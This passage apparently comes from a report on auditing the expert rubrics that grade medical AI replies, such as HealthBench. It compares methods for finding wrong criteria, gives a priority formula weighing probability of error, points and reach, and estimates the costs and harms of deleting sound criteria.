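| Method | What the audit screens | Expert effort | Best evidence on precision | Evidence on recall | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further experts | Every criterion, by a person | One to three reviews of every criterion, plus adjudication | None for the 6.1% that experts disputed in the study by Akyürek and colleagues, because nobody adjudicated them | None from a sample with a known number of errors | False beliefs that specialists share |
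| Published literature | Every factual claim, by a model or a person | A specialist compares each contradiction with its source | Unknown for the 28 contradictions that Kaul and Khurshid found | None | Errors in the guideline itself, wrong points, criteria with no factual claim |
| Model-raised disputes | Every criterion, by a model | One to three reviews of each flag | 80% of 50 computed medical labels (Ye and colleagues); 58% of 363 human labels (Philippov and colleagues) | None, because neither team sampled the unflagged items at random | Mistakes that models share, wrong points |
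| Failures of strong models | Models' replies and the grader's verdicts | About two reviews of each failure | 57% of 250 physics questions (Ansari and colleagues) | At most 47% on CMT-Benchmark, if the filter flags only questions the model never solved | Wrong or lenient criteria that the model meets |

The precision figures in the last two rows come from questions with a single answer, and precision may well be lower on physicians' rubrics. A developer can replace these figures with ones from a pilot. With two reviews per criterion, a pilot on 300 flagged criteria would cost $4,500. Reviewing a random sample of 300 unflagged criteria to estimate recall would cost another $4,500.

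### Deciding what to review first

The cost model treats every error as equally important, but a wrong 10-point criterion that scores thousands of replies does more damage than a wrong 1-point criterion that scores a few. An auditor can rank the queue by expected damage:

priority = probability of error × size of the points × number of replies the criterion scores in training

The size of the points is their absolute value, so −8 counts as 8. The probability that a flagged criterion is wrong can come from the precision of earlier flags of the same kind. If experts confirmed errors in 40% of the criteria that a guideline seemed to contradict, each new flag of that kind starts at 0.4.

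| Criterion | Probability of error | Points | Replies scored | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards a treatment that a new guideline may have dropped | 0.40 | 7 | 2,000 | 5,600 |
| Rewards a dose that one model run disputed | 0.10 | 10 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Breaks off in the middle of a sentence | 0.90 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,800 |

This ranking puts the treatment first, even though it is more likely to be right than wrong. Ranking by probability of error alone would put the unfinished sentence first, which is the least harmful of the three.

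Review time can change the order. Suppose the treatment takes 20 minutes to check against the guideline, the dose 5 minutes and the unfinished sentence 1 minute. Dividing each priority by its review time gives 280, 800 and 1,800 per minute, which reverses the order. This ranking is better when experts won't have time to finish the queue. The unfinished sentence may not need a physician, since a lower-paid editor could handle it.

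The formula needs two adjustments. Ten points matter more in a rubric with 25 positive points than in one with 100, so when rubrics differ much in size, an auditor should divide a criterion's points by its rubric's positive total. And when training compares replies to the same prompt, a criterion that every reply fails lowers all their scores equally and doesn't change their ranking, so counting only replies to prompts where the verdicts on that criterion differ is more accurate. A criterion excluded this way can still distort a published score, and it may start to matter in training once a few replies meet it.

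Some claims recur across many rubrics, and the auditor should count how often each one is used, since one expert decision can correct every use. Similarly, when a physician's answer showed Ye and colleagues that the model consistently misapplied a scoring rule, they also revised the new labels for other patients with the same score.

### The cost of deleting a sound criterion

Adjudicators will sometimes uphold a mistaken objection, and a sound criterion is then deleted from the rubric. Replies that omit what that criterion required no longer lose points, so training stops encouraging including it. None of these audits measured the harm from such deletions, but the number of them is easy to estimate.

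Suppose adjudicators review the 2,428 flagged HealthBench criteria from the earlier example and delete every wrong one, but also 5% of the sound ones. At 30% precision, they remove 728 wrong criteria and 85 sound ones, about one sound criterion for every nine wrong ones. At 10% precision, they remove 243 wrong criteria and 109 sound ones, almost one for every two. A low-precision filter therefore wastes experts' time and damages the rubric.

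Reviewing each proposed deletion once more is cheap by comparison. In the 30% case, another physician would read 813 criteria for about $6,100. If that physician restored four in five of the correct ones, each correct criterion restored would cost about $90. That physician might also restore some wrong criteria, so the two physicians should discuss the cases where they disagree.

How sure an adjudicator needs to be depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the criterion is wrong, B the harm of leaving a wrong criterion in place and H the harm of deleting a sound one. Deletion is the better choice when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means:

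p > H ÷ (B + H)

If deleting a correct criterion does as much harm as keeping a wrong one, the adjudicator should delete a criterion when it is more likely wrong than right. For a criterion that checks whether a reply sends someone with chest pain to hospital, deleting a correct version might do four times as much harm as keeping a wrong one. The adjudicator should then delete it only if it is more than 80% likely to be wrong.

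Repairing a criterion often avoids this choice. Hisada and colleagues resolved the contradictions in the breastfeeding mother's rubric without deleting any criteria. In a rubric on cholesterol screening, a reviewer wanted to delete the 5-point criterion "The response has no factually incorrect information", arguing that nobody could judge it and that more specific criteria already covered it. The adjudicators kept it. The reviewer had a point, since a grader can't apply that criterion without checking every fact in the reply, but without it a grader couldn't penalize a false statement that no other criterion mentioned.

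Automatic replacement can also introduce errors. In the 50 medical cases that physicians worked out, it would have spoiled more than one correct label for every four wrong ones it fixed. Training still went better on the new labels, so a developer who can't afford experts might reasonably accept that rate. Having experts review all 286 doubtful labels once would take about 95 hours, assuming 20 minutes per label. At $150 an hour, that would cost $14,300, which is modest for a test that many developers use.
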